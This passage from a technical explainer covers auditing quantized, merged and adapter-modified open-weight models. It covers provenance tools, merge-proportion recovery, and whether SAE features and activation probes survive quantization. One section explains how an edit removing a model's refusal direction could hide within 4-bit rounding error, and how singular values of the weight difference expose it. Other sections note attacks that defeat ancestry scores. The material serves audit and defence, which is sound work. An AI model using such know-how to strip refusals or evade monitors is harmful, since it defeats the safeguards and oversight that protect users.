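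The number of processor threads shouldn't affect the result, because llama.cpp assigns whole rows to each thread and rounds each row independently. A different processor or compiler might still change which step size is chosen when two candidates are nearly tied. If nearly all the codes agree and the rest differ by one, a different processor or compiler is a plausible cause, and the auditor can test this by repeating the conversion on hardware like the maker's. If one group of tensors differs throughout and the others match exactly, an override or an edit is more likely.

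### Comparing the expanded weights

If the auditor can't repeat the conversion, the other check is to expand the deployed file to full precision and compare it with the source, tensor by tensor. llama.cpp has code to turn each of its common formats back into 32-bit numbers. A standard measure is the cosine similarity between the source weights *a* and the expanded weights *b*,

cos(*a*, *b*) = *a*·*b* / (‖*a*‖ ‖*b*‖),

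which is 1 if the two lists are proportional and close to 0 if they are unrelated. For the first four weights in the example, it is 0.999 with a step of 0.1 and 0.989 with a step of 0.3.

Comparing individual weights is a sharper test. Plain rounding moves a weight by at most half a step, so with a step of 0.1, 0.42 can become 0.4 but not 0.6. A converter that optimizes its step sizes may exceed this limit for a few weights. If weights throughout a tensor exceed it, the file probably came from different weights or from a method like GPTQ.

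The auditor should also make a reference conversion with the most likely settings, even if some are guesses. If one layer's error in the deployed file is three times that in the reference and the other layers agree, that layer deserves a closer look. An average over the whole model could easily hide the difference.

### How often is the parent recorded?

Both checks need a candidate source. Hugging Face has a field for naming the base model, but *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) found it filled in for only 29.6% of 1.92 million models. *TensorDex* (Lan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analysed all 2.75 million model repositories in March 2026 and found usable information about the model's family in only 25.8%. Even among the most downloaded fifth, 54.3% had no such information.

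A completed field can also be wrong. Lan and colleagues point out that users often copy metadata from other repositories or edit it in ways that break the true lineage. *Unsupervised Model Tree Heritage Recovery* (2024) checked 500 model cards by hand and found that many named the original base model instead of the immediate parent. This error can be serious for an audit, because a GGUF whose card names Llama-3.1-8B may come from the instruct version or from a fine-tune of it, and a refusal direction measured on one of these models may not apply to the others.

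### modelDNA: finding the parent from a sample

Several research groups have shown that a model's weights contain enough information to identify its parent. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, turned some of these methods into a tool that compares a model with 37 well-known base models. Fewer than 30% of Hugging Face models name a parent, according to *We Should Chart an Atlas of All the World's Models* (Horwitz, Kurer and colleagues, 2025), so over 70% have no documented parent. Bin Adil and Aamir cite that paper to justify their tool but put the share at over 60%, which is the paper's figure for models with no documentation of any kind.

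modelDNA doesn't download the whole model. It reads the file headers to find where each tensor begins, then requests small pieces of the tensors over the internet. For a 7-billion-parameter model it reads 100–300 MB of about 15 GB, which takes around two minutes. From each weight matrix it takes 32 blocks of 16,384 consecutive weights, about half a million in all. It chooses the positions by hashing a fixed seed, the matrix's role and the layer number. Two models with the same shapes therefore give samples from identical positions, and the cosine between the samples estimates the cosine between the full matrices.

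The tool also records the small normalization vectors, how the spread of the weights varies from layer to layer, and some of the matrices' singular values. Singular values measure how strongly a matrix stretches its inputs in different directions. A logistic regression combines these measurements into a probability of ancestry. The tool reports a parent at 0.90 or above and labels results from 0.50 to 0.90 unresolved.

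Each similarity measure needs its own baseline. In July 2025 an anonymous group reported a correlation of 0.927 between the layer-by-layer spreads of Huawei's Pangu Pro MoE and Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B, and Huawei denied that its model was derived from Alibaba's. Unrelated models typically score 0.3 to 0.7 on this measure, so 0.927 is high, but less striking than it would be on a measure where unrelated models score zero, such as the cosine between sampled weights.

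Bin Adil and Aamir tested modelDNA on models whose parents are confirmed in the publishers' own documents. The main test had 13 derived models and 107 unrelated pairs. modelDNA ranked the right parent first for all 13, and its lowest probability for a true parent was 0.943. Its highest probability for an unrelated pair was 0.660, so it made no false identifications. This is a good result, but the test was small. The 107 pairs aren't independent, because the same models recur, but even if they were, a tool that wrongly matched almost 3% of unrelated pairs could have made no errors on this test.

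modelDNA also reads GGUF files, expanding the blocks it samples and undoing llama.cpp's reordering of the attention rows. In one test, it read 149 MB of a 4.4 GB Q4_K_M file of Mistral-7B-v0.1. The sampled weights had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the bf16 original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape, so the parent was still identifiable after four-bit rounding. GPTQ and AWQ files are harder because modelDNA can't unpack their 4-bit weights. In a separate test on a GPTQ copy, it used the remaining tensors to rank the right parent first but didn't give a verdict.

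### Why a high score doesn't show an unaltered copy

The score of 0.998 is strong evidence that the file descends from Mistral-7B-v0.1, but a quantized fine-tune could have scored about the same. Nous-Hermes-llama-2-7b, a fine-tune of Llama-2-7b, had a cosine similarity of 0.9998 with its base, higher than the quantized Mistral had with its own. modelDNA wrongly labelled this fine-tune a quantized copy. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that the tool also makes the opposite mistake, classifying 4-bit copies of an unaltered base as fine-tunes, with a note that they may be quantized copies.

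A cosine of 0.9998 corresponds to a difference about 2% as large as the weights, and 0.998 to about 6%. Rounding to 4 bits therefore changed Mistral's weights about three times as much, relative to their size, as a complete fine-tune changed Llama's. If somebody fine-tunes a model lightly and then quantizes it, the rounding errors can outweigh the fine-tune's changes in any overall score.

An edit that removes a model's refusals can be small enough to hide in quantization error. Suppose somebody removes a refusal direction *r*, scaled to length 1, from every matrix *W* that writes to the activations, so that *W*′ = *W* − *rr*ᵀ*W*. If *W* spreads its output evenly over 4,096 directions, the edit changes *W* by 1/√4096, or about 1.6%, of its norm, and the cosine between *W* and *W*′ is 0.9999. After 4-bit quantization, the edited model and the original would both have a cosine of about 0.998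 with the audited checkpoint.

The auditor can still find such an edit by subtracting the source matrix from the expanded one and computing the singular values of the difference. Rounding errors are close to random, but this edit changes the matrix along a single direction, which produces one unusually large singular value. In a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix with 6% rounding errors that behave like random noise, that value would be about eight times the largest that rounding alone would produce. This test needs the whole matrix, so modelDNA's scattered samples aren't enough. A fine-tune that makes many small changes in different directions would be harder to detect.

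### A test that survives reshuffled neurons

Ordinary weight comparison can fail if someone has tried to disguise the model. Swapping two hidden units in a feed-forward block, along with their incoming and outgoing weights, moves the weights to new positions without changing the output. Thakur and Khoury (2026), in *Training Leaves Traces*, shuffled the units in fine-tuned models from four families, including Llama and Qwen, and the cosine similarity between weights fell by over 93% in every case.

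Their own score avoids this problem by multiplying the matrices that lead into and out of each block, *M* = *W*_out *W*_in. If *P* is the matrix that shuffles the hidden units, the new product is

(*W*_out *P*ᵀ)(*P W*_in) = *W*_out *W*_in,

because *P*ᵀ*P* is the identity matrix. The product is the same as before. Trained models tend to have a component along the identity in *M* even when they are unrelated, so the method subtracts it. It then takes the cosine between what remains in the two models' matching blocks and averages over blocks.

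Thakur and Khoury tested the score on small GPT-2-style models with about 30 million parameters, three of which served as test ancestors.

| Relation to the original | Average score |
|---|---|
| Quantized to 8 or 6 bits | 0.999 |
| With a LoRA adapter merged in | 0.998 |
| Fine-tuned for one pass through the data | 0.980 |
| Pruned, with 30–70% of weights removed | 0.937 |
| Trained separately on the original's outputs | 0.002 |
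| Trained independently | 0.003 |

The score separates related models from unrelated ones very well here, but it is almost the same for quantized copies and models with merged adapters. Like modelDNA, it can identify ancestry but can't show that a copy is unaltered. Results were similar on full-size models. Llama-2-7B-chat scored 0.995 against the Llama-2 base and Vicuna-7B scored 0.996, while seven independently trained models with similar architectures scored no more than 0.0004. CodeLlama-7B, which had much more additional training, scored 0.336. Because a heavily retrained descendant can score low, a low score has to be compared with the scores of unrelated models.

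The method is more limited than modelDNA in some ways. Both models must have the same number of layers and the same width, and the score is symmetric, so it can't show which model came first. A determined person can also lower the score. In a test on small networks, an attack lowered it to the level of unrelated models while reducing performance by only 1.5%. modelDNA relies on singular values when somebody has shuffled a model, but a simpler singular-value comparison did poorly in Thakur and Khoury's GPT-2 tests even without shuffling. Plain weight comparison is usually enough for an ordinary community conversion, but comparing block products is better if the auditor suspects that someone has disguised the model.

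### Recovering the proportions of a merge

A merge has several parents, and the auditor would like to know how much each contributed. Suppose a base model has just two weights, (1, 1). One fine-tune of it has the weights (1.2, 1), another has (1, 1.4), and the merge has (1.14, 1.12). Subtracting the base leaves what each model changed:

- first parent: (0.2, 0)
- second parent: (0, 0.4)
- merge: (0.14, 0.12)

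The merge contains 0.14/0.2 = 70% of the first parent's change and 0.12/0.4 = 30% of the second's, so it is a 70:30 blend. The same calculation works with millions of weights, except that no proportions will fit perfectly. The auditor then uses least squares, choosing the proportions β₁ and β₂ that make

‖(*y* − *x*₀) − β₁(*x*₁ − *x*₀) − β₂(*x*₂ − *x*₀)‖²

as small as possible, where *y* is the merge, *x*₀ the base, and *x*₁ and *x*₂ the parents. The base's own share is 1 − β₁ − β₂.

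Subtracting the base weights is essential because two fine-tunes of one model often have a cosine similarity above 0.99. The raw weights barely distinguish them, so a little noise can cause large errors in the estimated proportions. The changes made by separate training runs are easier to distinguish because they usually point in very different directions.

Bin Adil and Aamir apply this to the samples modelDNA already collects. The samples come from the same positions in every model, so if a merge is a weighted average of its parents' weights, its samples are the same weighted average of their samples. They tested this on merges with published recipes. NeuralPipe-7B-slerp blends two Mistral fine-tunes in proportions that vary by layer, with opposite patterns for the attention and feed-forward matrices. The recovered attention proportions had a correlation of 0.999 with the published curve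 and a largest error of 0.048. The correlation for the feed-forward matrices was 0.970, and the main error was in the first layer, where the two parents are so nearly identical that no method could separate them.

Monarch-7B combines three models in published proportions of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30. The tool's estimates were close, at 0.371, 0.347 and 0.291, but it did not classify the model as a merge. It applies that label only when the mixture removes at least 30% of the difference left by the best single parent, because an ordinary fine-tune can reach about 25% by chance when the tool adds an irrelevant second parent. Monarch's mixture removed only 21.9%, so the test could not rule out an ordinary fine-tune of one parent. Monarch's maker used DARE, which randomly drops part of each parent's changes, and two of the parents had very similar changes to begin with.

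The biggest weakness is that the auditor has to name the candidates. If the second parent were missing from the two-weight example, the fit would give 70% to the first parent and 30% to the base, with 0.12 of the second weight's change unexplained. A similar error occurred with AlphaMonarch-7B, a descendant of Monarch-7B. The fit gave Monarch a share of 1.000 when it was on the candidate list, but when the list had only earlier ancestors, one of them got 0.44, which could easily be mistaken for part of a merge recipe. The tool also rejects merges that change the number of layers. Three test cases, all from the Mistral family, are too few to show how well it works elsewhere.

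Recovered proportions are estimates, so they don't establish a known transformation on their own, but they can help the auditor find the recipe. If repeating the merge from the parents' exact commits gives the deployed tensors, the evidence is as strong as that from a repeated quantization. Repeating a DARE merge also requires the random seed.

### What an adapter file records

A LoRA adapter adds *sBA* to the weight matrix, where *B* and *A* are thin matrices and *s* is a scaling factor. If the operator loads the adapter alongside the base, tracing the build is fairly simple because the base's files can still match the audited ones exactly. The auditor only has to add the adapter's hash and scaling factor to the record.

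An adapter's files are weak evidence about which base model it was trained on. PEFT, Hugging Face's adapter library, saves a configuration file with the name of the base model, the adapter's rank and scaling, and the layers it changes. The file has a field for the base model's revision, but this is often empty, and the file doesn't include a hash of the base model's weights. The name may just be the path to a folder on the trainer's computer. An adapter trained on Llama-3.1-8B will also load on the instruct version without an error, because the matrices have the same shapes.

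To check an adapter merged into a 16-bit checkpoint, the auditor can repeat the merge in the same number format and compare tensor hashes. Without the adapter file, the auditor can subtract the original matrices from the merged ones. A rank-16 adapter can change a matrix in at most 16 independent directions, so the difference should have no more than 16 large singular values, with any small remaining ones due to rounding. This pattern shows that the change has the form of an adapter, but not what the adapter does.

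### Does it matter whether the adapter or the rounding comes first?

An operator can merge the adapter into the 16-bit weights and quantize the result, or quantize the base and add the adapter when the model runs. The two methods give different weights, even with the same base, adapter and recipe. The table uses the earlier weights and a step of 0.1.

| Base weight | Adapter adds | Exact sum | Merge, then quantize | Quantize, then add |
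|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.42 | 0.04 | 0.46 | 0.5 | 0.44 |
| −0.10 | 0.03 | −0.07 | −0.1 | −0.07 |
| 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.1 | 0.03 |
| −0.70 | 0 | −0.70 | −0.7 | −0.7 |

If the operator merges the adapter before quantizing, rounding also affects the adapter's changes. The first weight jumps to 0.5, and the second returns to −0.1, which erases the adapter's change to it. If the operator quantizes first, the adapter's changes stay intact but are added to a base that already contains rounding errors. A record that lists the base, the adapter and "Q4_K_M" but not the order of the two steps could therefore describe either build.

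Many adapters are trained on an already quantized base, a method called QLoRA. In *Pramana*, for example, Sathish (2026) trained adapters this way on 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2-3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. During such training, the adapter can learn to compensate for some of the base's rounding errors. The 16-bit original doesn't have those errors, so merging the adapter into it produces a combination that nobody trained. Quantizing the merged model to Q4_K_M then introduces new errors. The auditor has to record both the version of the base used in training and the one in the deployed build.

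### Models trained on another model's outputs

Weight comparison can't detect distillation, in which a developer trains one model (the student) to imitate another's answers. A student that starts from random weights inherits none of the original's. In Thakur and Khoury's tests, students scored 0.002 against the models they had imitated, about the same as unrelated models. A "no match" result therefore doesn't mean that two models were developed independently.

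Comparing a build's outputs with those of the audited checkpoint might show whether one derives from the other. In *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models*, Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena (2025) give two models the same random prompts and count how often they choose the same next token. They then check whether the agreement is significantly higher than with unrelated control models. On more than 600 models with up to 4 billion parameters, 90–95% of the pairs the test identified were parent and child, and it found 80–90% of all such pairs. The test needs no access to the weights, so it also works on hosted models.

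However, the test was designed to find fine-tunes, and a student model that imitates its teacher closely enough could also pass it. A pass would be useful evidence in a dispute over copying, but it could mislead an auditor interested in the model's internals. If the student was trained from fresh weights, neuron 2,031 in its layer 14 has no particular relation to the neuron with the same number in the teacher.

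## Do neurons and sparse autoencoder features survive quantization?

Tracing a Q4_K_M file back to the audited checkpoint shows where the user's weights came from, but not whether neuron 2,031 or a particular SAE feature still does what the audit found. Rounding changes most of the weights slightly, and the errors add up as activations pass through the layers. Experiments so far suggest that 8-bit rounding leaves most features nearly unchanged. Below 8 bits, the results depend heavily on the rounding method, the layer and the measure of similarity.

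### Duan's test with a fixed SAE

Duan (2026), in *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, compared individual features before and after rounding. The experiment ran the original model and a rounded copy on the same text, and passed both sets of activations through one SAE trained on the original. For Google's Gemma-2-2B, this was a published SAE for layer 12 with 16,384 features, and the text was about 500,000 tokens from Wikipedia. Each feature *j* then had two series of activations, *x*ₜ from the original model and *y*ₜ from the rounded one, and Duan computed their correlation,

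*c*ⱼ = Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)(*y*ₜ − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x*ₜ − *x̄*)² Σ(*y*ₜ − *ȳ*)²).

Duan counted a feature as survived if the correlation was above 0.9, degraded from 0.5 to 0.9, and damaged below 0.5. Suppose a feature's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 2. If rounding changes them to 0, 1, 5, 0 and 2, the correlation is 0.98 and the feature survives. If they become 0, 3, 4, 0 and 1, the correlation is 0.70 and the feature is degraded. Halving every activation gives a correlation of 1, because correlation ignores scale. A feature can therefore survive by this definition even if its activations no longer reach the fixed level that sets off an alarm.

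Duan repeated the test on Pythia-70M, a much smaller research model.

| Bits | Gemma: survived | Gemma: degraded | Gemma: damaged | Gemma: change in perplexity | Pythia: survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% | +2.6% | 98.3% |
| 7 | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% | −5.6% | 86.3% |
| 6 | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% | +4.0% | 62.4% |
| 5 | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% | +17.7% | 38.0% |
| 4 | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% | +46.1% | 14.5% |

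Perplexity is a standard measure of how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. At 7 bits, Gemma's perplexity improved even though almost a fifth of its features fell below the survival threshold. When the text was divided differently, perplexity also improved at 6 bits, by 3.5%, although only half the features survived. Someone who chose a bit-width by perplexity alone would have missed these losses.

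The perplexity result needs caution because Gemma did very badly even at 16 bits. Its perplexity was 459, against 68 for Pythia, which has about a thirtieth as many parameters. The two models use different tokenizers and Duan gave Gemma shorter blocks of text, but a gap this large suggests that something in the setup didn't suit Gemma. One possible cause is a missing start token, as Gemma models predict text poorly without it. The second method gave 46, which is still high. Rounding may have helped only because the conditions were poor, so the improvement might not occur in normal use. The survival figures come from the setup with the worse perplexity, so they also need repeating under better conditions.

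### Why strong features survive better

The best single predictor of survival was a feature's peak activation, the highest value it reached on any token in the original model. Among the quarter of Gemma's features with the lowest peaks, 5% survived at 6 bits, compared with 92% of the quarter with the highest. For Pythia, the figures were 13% and 96%. Duan also fitted a formula that predicts survival from four statistics of the original model. Given one Gemma feature that survived and one that didn't, the formula gave the survivor the higher score 97% of the time.

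A simple model shows why strength matters. If rounding adds independent noise with standard deviation σ to a feature whose own activations have standard deviation *s*, the expected correlation is

*c* = 1/√(1 + σ²/*s*²).

The correlation stays above 0.9 as long as the noise is less than about 48% of the feature's variation. The same amount of noise can leave a strong feature almost unchanged but overwhelm a weak one.

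Rare features were no more fragile than common ones of similar strength, and may have been less fragile. Auditors often care about rarely active features, such as one for instructions on making weapons, but the survival figures may not include such a feature. Duan counted only features that were active on more than one token in 1,000, which left 7,144 of Gemma's 16,384, and a feature for weapons instructions would probably be inactive on nearly all Wikipedia text.

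### Control runs on Pythia

Duan ran most of the controls on Pythia alone. Comparing the 16-bit model with itself gave a correlation of 1 for every active feature, so the measuring code didn't introduce differences. The amount of text made little difference to survival at 6 bits, which was 60.7–62.8% with 50,000 to 200,000 tokens and 63.0–64.4% on three random samples of 100,000 tokens.

The threshold mattered much more. Lowering it from 0.9 to 0.8 raised survival at 6 bits from 62.4% to 80.1%, and raising it to 0.95 lowered survival to 44.4%. None of these thresholds marks a point where a feature stops being useful, so the percentages depend partly on an arbitrary choice.

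Survival depended even more on the layer. At 5 bits, 94.7% of Pythia's active features survived at layer 2, but only 38.0% at layer 4. An auditor therefore can't apply a single survival rate to the whole model. Rounding errors building up through the network could explain the drop, though two layers of one small model can't establish a general rule. Duan tested only layer 12 of Gemma.

The comparison of the model with itself used the same program twice, so it didn't include the software differences that occur in deployment.

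### Does the 4-bit result apply to Q4_K_M?

Duan's INT4 is much cruder than the 4-bit files people usually download. It uses a single step size for a whole row of a weight matrix, and in Gemma-2-2B a row has thousands of weights, so one outlier affects all of them. Q4_K_M uses a separate step size for each group of 32 weights in its 4-bit tensors and keeps some matrices at 6 bits.

*The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs* (Hu and Ramachandran, 2026) measured how group size affects accuracy in eight models on 22 tasks. The models were rounded to 4 bits, first with one step size per row of weights and then with one for every 128 weights. The smaller groups recovered 33–79% of the accuracy gap between per-row rounding at 4 and 8 bits, and added only 0.146 bits per weight. Using GPTQ and AWQ as well brought much smaller further gains. Hu and Ramachandran chose per-row rounding for their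 main experiments because it does the most damage.

Comparing the weights before and after rounding gives a rough idea of where Q4_K_M would fall. Duan measured an average cosine similarity between the original and rounded Gemma weights of 0.981 at 4 bits, 0.996 at 5 bits and 0.999 at 6 bits. The test of modelDNA on a Q4_K_M copy of Mistral-7B gave 0.998, between Duan's 5-bit and 6-bit results. In Duan's Gemma experiment, 28% of features survived at 5 bits and 51% at 6. These survival rates don't predict the rate for Q4_K_M, because the models differ and the same total error can do more or less harm depending on which weights it affects. They do suggest that 12% is too pessimistic and that assuming nearly all features survive would be unwise. The 8-bit result is easier to apply, because Q8_0 uses smaller groups than Duan's INT8 and so should do at least as well on Gemma.

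### Has the feature disappeared or moved?

A low correlation doesn't show that the model has lost a concept. The SAE computes each feature by projecting the activation onto a fixed direction and applying a threshold. If the rounded model still represents "software vulnerability", but in a direction 30 degrees from the original, the old SAE picks up cos 30°, or 87%, of the signal, along with interference from other concepts that now overlap with the old direction. The correlation could fall below 0.9 even if a newly trained probe would detect the concept well.

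In either case, the auditor can't rely on the published feature to detect the concept in the rounded model. But the auditor could conclude that the model no longer represents the concept only if the concept had disappeared.

Training a new SAE on the rounded model might help tell these cases apart. In *Does Quantization impact Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models?*, Masti, Singhal and colleagues (2025) trained separate SAEs on 16-bit and 4-bit versions of Llama 3.2 1B. In both versions, they found a feature that responded to most numbers, and the two versions scored nearly the same on school mathematics problems (40.5% and 39.6%). But 65% of the features in the 4-bit model's SAE were never active, compared with 43% for the 16-bit model.

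That difference may be due more to the SAEs than to the model. When Masti and colleagues used another type of SAE, fewer than 1% of the features were inactive for either version. SAEs trained on the same data from different random starting points also learn substantially different features, according to earlier work that Duan cites. A fair comparison would therefore need several SAEs for each version of the model, to show how much SAEs vary without any quantization.

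### Do SAEs transfer to compressed models?

Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, reached a more optimistic conclusion than Duan. They found that SAEs trained on an original model worked well on the compressed version. All their experiments used pruning, which sets some weights to zero and leaves the rest at full precision, although their title and introduction refer to compression in general. They removed half the weights in the main matrices of GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2B using Wanda, a method that discards weights that are small or receive small inputs. They left quantization to future work.

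At layer 12 of the pruned Gemma, the original SAE explained 86.7% of the variance in the activations that pass between layers, and an SAE trained on the pruned model explained 88.3%. The comparison for the MLP (feed-forward) blocks is less reliable because the model's loss without any SAE should be the same in every row, but it is 5.06 in the original SAE's evaluation and about 3.13 in the others.

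*Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability*, a LessWrong post, applied a similar test to Gemma 3 4B and 12B, quantized to 8 and 4 bits with the bitsandbytes library. The share of variance that the original SAE failed to explain barely changed between 16 and 4 bits, rising from 0.35% to 0.38% for the 4B model and from 0.42% to 0.44% for the 12B model. Quantization had changed the activations by more than the SAE's normal reconstruction error, so the test had some chance of detecting a failure.

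Good reconstruction is compatible with Duan's results. Reconstruction compares the SAE's output with the activations of the model it is running on. If rounding caused a model to activate its "Spanish" feature instead of its "French" feature on French text, the SAE could still reconstruct the new activation perfectly. Duan's correlation would drop for both features because it compares their activations with those in the original model on the same tokens.

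Weak features also contribute little to the total variance. If a strong feature adds 10 units in one direction and a weak one adds 1 unit at right angles, losing the weak one reduces the squared length from 101 to 100, about 1%. Reconstruction could therefore stay almost the same even if most of the weak features had become unreliable.

Duan also pruned Gemma-2-2B, removing the smallest 16% of the weights so that its perplexity was close to the 6-bit model's. At layer 12, 61% of the active features fell below the survival threshold, and 6-bit rounding had also pushed most of these below it. Wanda damages a model less than removing the smallest weights does, so we can't infer from this how many features survived in Gupte and colleagues' model. But it shows that good reconstruction alone isn't enough reason to assume that each feature kept its meaning.

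### Counting neurons and matching them

*Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (Singh and Sajjad, 2025) found no drastic change in the neurons of models quantized to 8 and 4 bits. The study examined three layers in each of six models, including Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B. One measure was the share of dead neurons, which stay at or near zero on every input. In the first layer of OPT-6.7B, 23.4% of neurons were dead at 16, 8 and 4 bits.

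The number of salient neurons, those with an especially large influence on the answer, changed more. Mistral-7B had 1,487 at 16 bits, 1,479 at 8 bits and 1,113 at 4 bits. In its first layer alone, the number fell from 513 to 142 at 4 bits. Phi-2, by contrast, had more salient neurons after quantization.

These counts describe the whole population of neurons. If 100 neurons were salient before quantization and a completely different 100 afterwards, the count would be the same. Singh and Sajjad's results therefore don't conflict with Duan's and can't show whether neuron 2,031 still responds to the same text.

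Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026) came closer to answering that question in *From Signal Degradation to Computation Collapse* by comparing the most active 1% of neurons in the original and GPTQ-quantized versions of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the subject in a factual prompt. At 4 bits, the two sets still overlapped heavily. At 2 bits, only about a tenth of the neurons in either set were in both, and over 30% of the signals that control whether neurons are active had changed sign.

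The studies measure different things, and most of them use different compression methods.

| Study | Compression | What it compares | What it could miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Duan | Whole-row rounding, 8 to 4 bits | Each feature's activations on the same tokens | Changes of scale; concepts that have moved |
| *Understanding the effects of compression on model performance and interpretability* | bitsandbytes, 8 and 4 bits | A model's activations and the SAE's reconstruction of them | Features that are active on different text |
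| Gupte and colleagues | Wanda pruning, half the weights | The original SAE and one trained on the pruned model | Features whose meaning has changed |
| Singh and Sajjad | bitsandbytes, 8 and 4 bits | Numbers of dead, salient and redundant neurons | Different neurons in the same categories |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mainly GPTQ, 4 and 2 bits | Which neurons are most active at one token | Changes among weaker neurons |

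Duan's measure is the most relevant for an auditor who wants to reuse a particular SAE feature, despite the crude rounding. The other measures are more useful for judging whether the SAE as a whole, or the model's general organisation, is still recognisable.

### A classifier that can identify the bit-width

Izawa, Minegishi and Yamakata (October 2026) showed in *Anosognosia in LLMs* that quantization is easy to detect from a model's activations. They gave the same questions to 16-bit copies of four models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, and to 8-bit and 4-bit copies quantized with GPTQ. They then tested whether a linear classifier could identify the copy from its activations at the last token of the prompt.

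Before the first quantized layer, the classifier was right a third of the time, no better than guessing. Its accuracy was nearly 100% immediately after that layer, stayed there through the middle of the network, and remained above 80% in the last third. Using only the length of the activation vectors gave at most about 60% accuracy, while using only their direction worked as well as using the full activations.

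The models' answers contained far less evidence of which copy wrote them. Izawa and colleagues fed the answers from all three copies into the 16-bit model and trained a classifier on the resulting activations. It identified the source just under 40% of the time. Models trained for the task could still pick out the 4-bit answer over 85% of the time when they compared answers from all three copies, but they did little better than chance with a single answer.

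Near-perfect detection sounds alarming, but a classifier can combine thousands of tiny differences that have no noticeable effect individually. Suppose an activation has 4,096 independent entries, and quantization shifts the average of each by 5% of its standard deviation. A classifier that adds up the evidence from all of them sees the two groups separated by

0.05 × √4096 = 3.2 standard deviations,

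and identifies the right copy about 95% of the time. With a shift of 10%, it is right more than 99.9% of the time. But a probe for deception that points in an unrelated direction would typically see a shift of only 5% or 10% of a standard deviation, which would change few of its verdicts.

The signal is also specific to the quantization method. Izawa and colleagues trained an adapter that let the models report their own bit-width correctly, but it failed on other quantization methods and even on GPTQ with a different group size. It had learned one method's particular pattern of errors. Such a pattern shows that the weights differ, which the auditor already knew, but not that any particular feature has changed.

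Hu and Ramachandran found that changes in the direction of internal patterns can also be a poor guide to changes in ability. For each of their 22 tasks, they recorded how the attention heads' activations differed from their average across tasks, and measured how much the direction of this pattern changed at 4 bits. Tasks with larger changes seemed to lose more accuracy, with a correlation of 0.38, but this fell to 0.05 after they accounted for the model and the type of task. Changes in the size of the pattern did predict accuracy loss. Duan's correlation ignores size, so it would be worth measuring both direction and size.

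### Circuits and causal effects

A circuit is a set of neurons or attention heads that together carry out a task. No published study appears to have worked out a complete circuit in a full-precision model and then repeated the analysis on a version with quantized weights. *PAHQ* (2025) uses mixed precision to speed up the search for circuits, not to test whether they survive quantization.

In the closest work, Zhou and colleagues studied how Llama-3.1-8B recalls facts. They took questions that the 16-bit model answered correctly and the 4-bit model got wrong, and copied activations from the 16-bit model into the 4-bit model, one layer and token position at a time. Copying an early-layer activation at the last token of the subject substantially raised the probability of the right answer. The 4-bit model's later layers could therefore still use the information when it came from the 16-bit model.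 Setting activations to zero showed that both models depended on the same token and layers. At 2 bits, both patterns disappeared.

This is good evidence that 4-bit GPTQ preserved the general route by which the model recalls a fact. It doesn't establish that the same heads or neurons are responsible, because each intervention replaced the entire activation at one layer and position. Hu and Ramachandran's results also suggest that the layers most important for an answer aren't necessarily the ones that quantization damages most. Prediction depended most on the first and last MLP blocks, but restoring those layers to 8 bits recovered no more than 13% of the lost accuracy in six of nine models.

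Pruning experiments show that a circuit can fail even when all its components are still present, so an auditor can't rely on checking for them. GPT-2 has a well-studied circuit of 26 attention heads that identifies who receives something. If a sentence mentions Mary and John and then says that John gave a drink to someone, the circuit helps the model predict "Mary" as the recipient. Faumi and Sumanathilaka (2026), in *Mechanistic Failure Modes of Weight Pruning in Transformer Language Models*, removed 30% of the model's MLP neurons and left every head in place. Accuracy fell from 94.8% to 17.7% because heads that normally copy the right name now mostly attended to the wrong one. One of these heads gave 12% of its attention to the right name and 60% to the wrong one.

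The reversal is clear, but their explanation for it is doubtful, because they say that pruning removed the largest neurons although their method removed the smallest. Perplexity also rose from 11.5 to 74.6, far more damage than one would expect from ordinary 4-bit quantization. The experiment shows that a circuit can fail in this way, but it gives no reason to think that one would in a typical Q4_K_M file.

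Similarly, no published test appears to show whether SAE features that survive quantization by Duan's measure keep their effect on the model's output, and Duan names this as the next step. The available evidence again comes from pruning. Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026), in *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, found that how well a feature survived pruning did not predict how much it affected the model's output. Gupte and colleagues edited features in pruned Gemma to change one fact, such as a city's country, without changing others. The original SAE scored 0.58 on that test, close to the 0.64 scored by an SAE trained on the pruned model, so at least some of its features still had useful effects. Gupte and colleagues did not compare each feature's effect before and after pruning.

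Quantization might disrupt how features work together even if each feature keeps its own effect. *Saying, Not Knowing* found that heavily quantized small models could still write rare words that they could no longer define. It suggests that one slightly blurred feature may be enough to recall a word, while defining it requires many such features to work together. This is a hypothesis, because the study tested the models' answers but didn't examine their activations.

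## Do probes and steering directions still work on quantized and adapted builds?

A probe or a refusal direction combines thousands of activation entries into one number. Small errors in those entries partly cancel, so a probe could keep working after rounding that disturbs many individual SAE features. Experiments mostly support this for quantization. Adapters are riskier, and in the largest test they greatly reduced probe accuracy in nearly half the cases. That test measured how well probes rank prompts, which a probe can still do correctly when its alarm threshold has stopped working.

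### Duan's test of frozen probes

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained linear probes on two 16-bit chat models, Gemma-2-2B-it and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and applied them without retraining to altered copies of the same models. The probes had four tasks:

- detecting harmful requests;
- detecting personal information, such as names and addresses;
- telling high-stakes situations from low-stakes ones, using artificial examples built from templates;
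- telling unsafe requests from safe ones that merely sound unsafe, a task Duan calls refusal-compliance.

Each probe used the activations at the last token of the prompt from one of six layers. The 12 kinds of update were five quantization methods, three LoRA adapters loaded alongside the model, the same three merged into it, and one QLoRA adapter. Three of the quantization methods were available only for Qwen, which left 2,520 cases.

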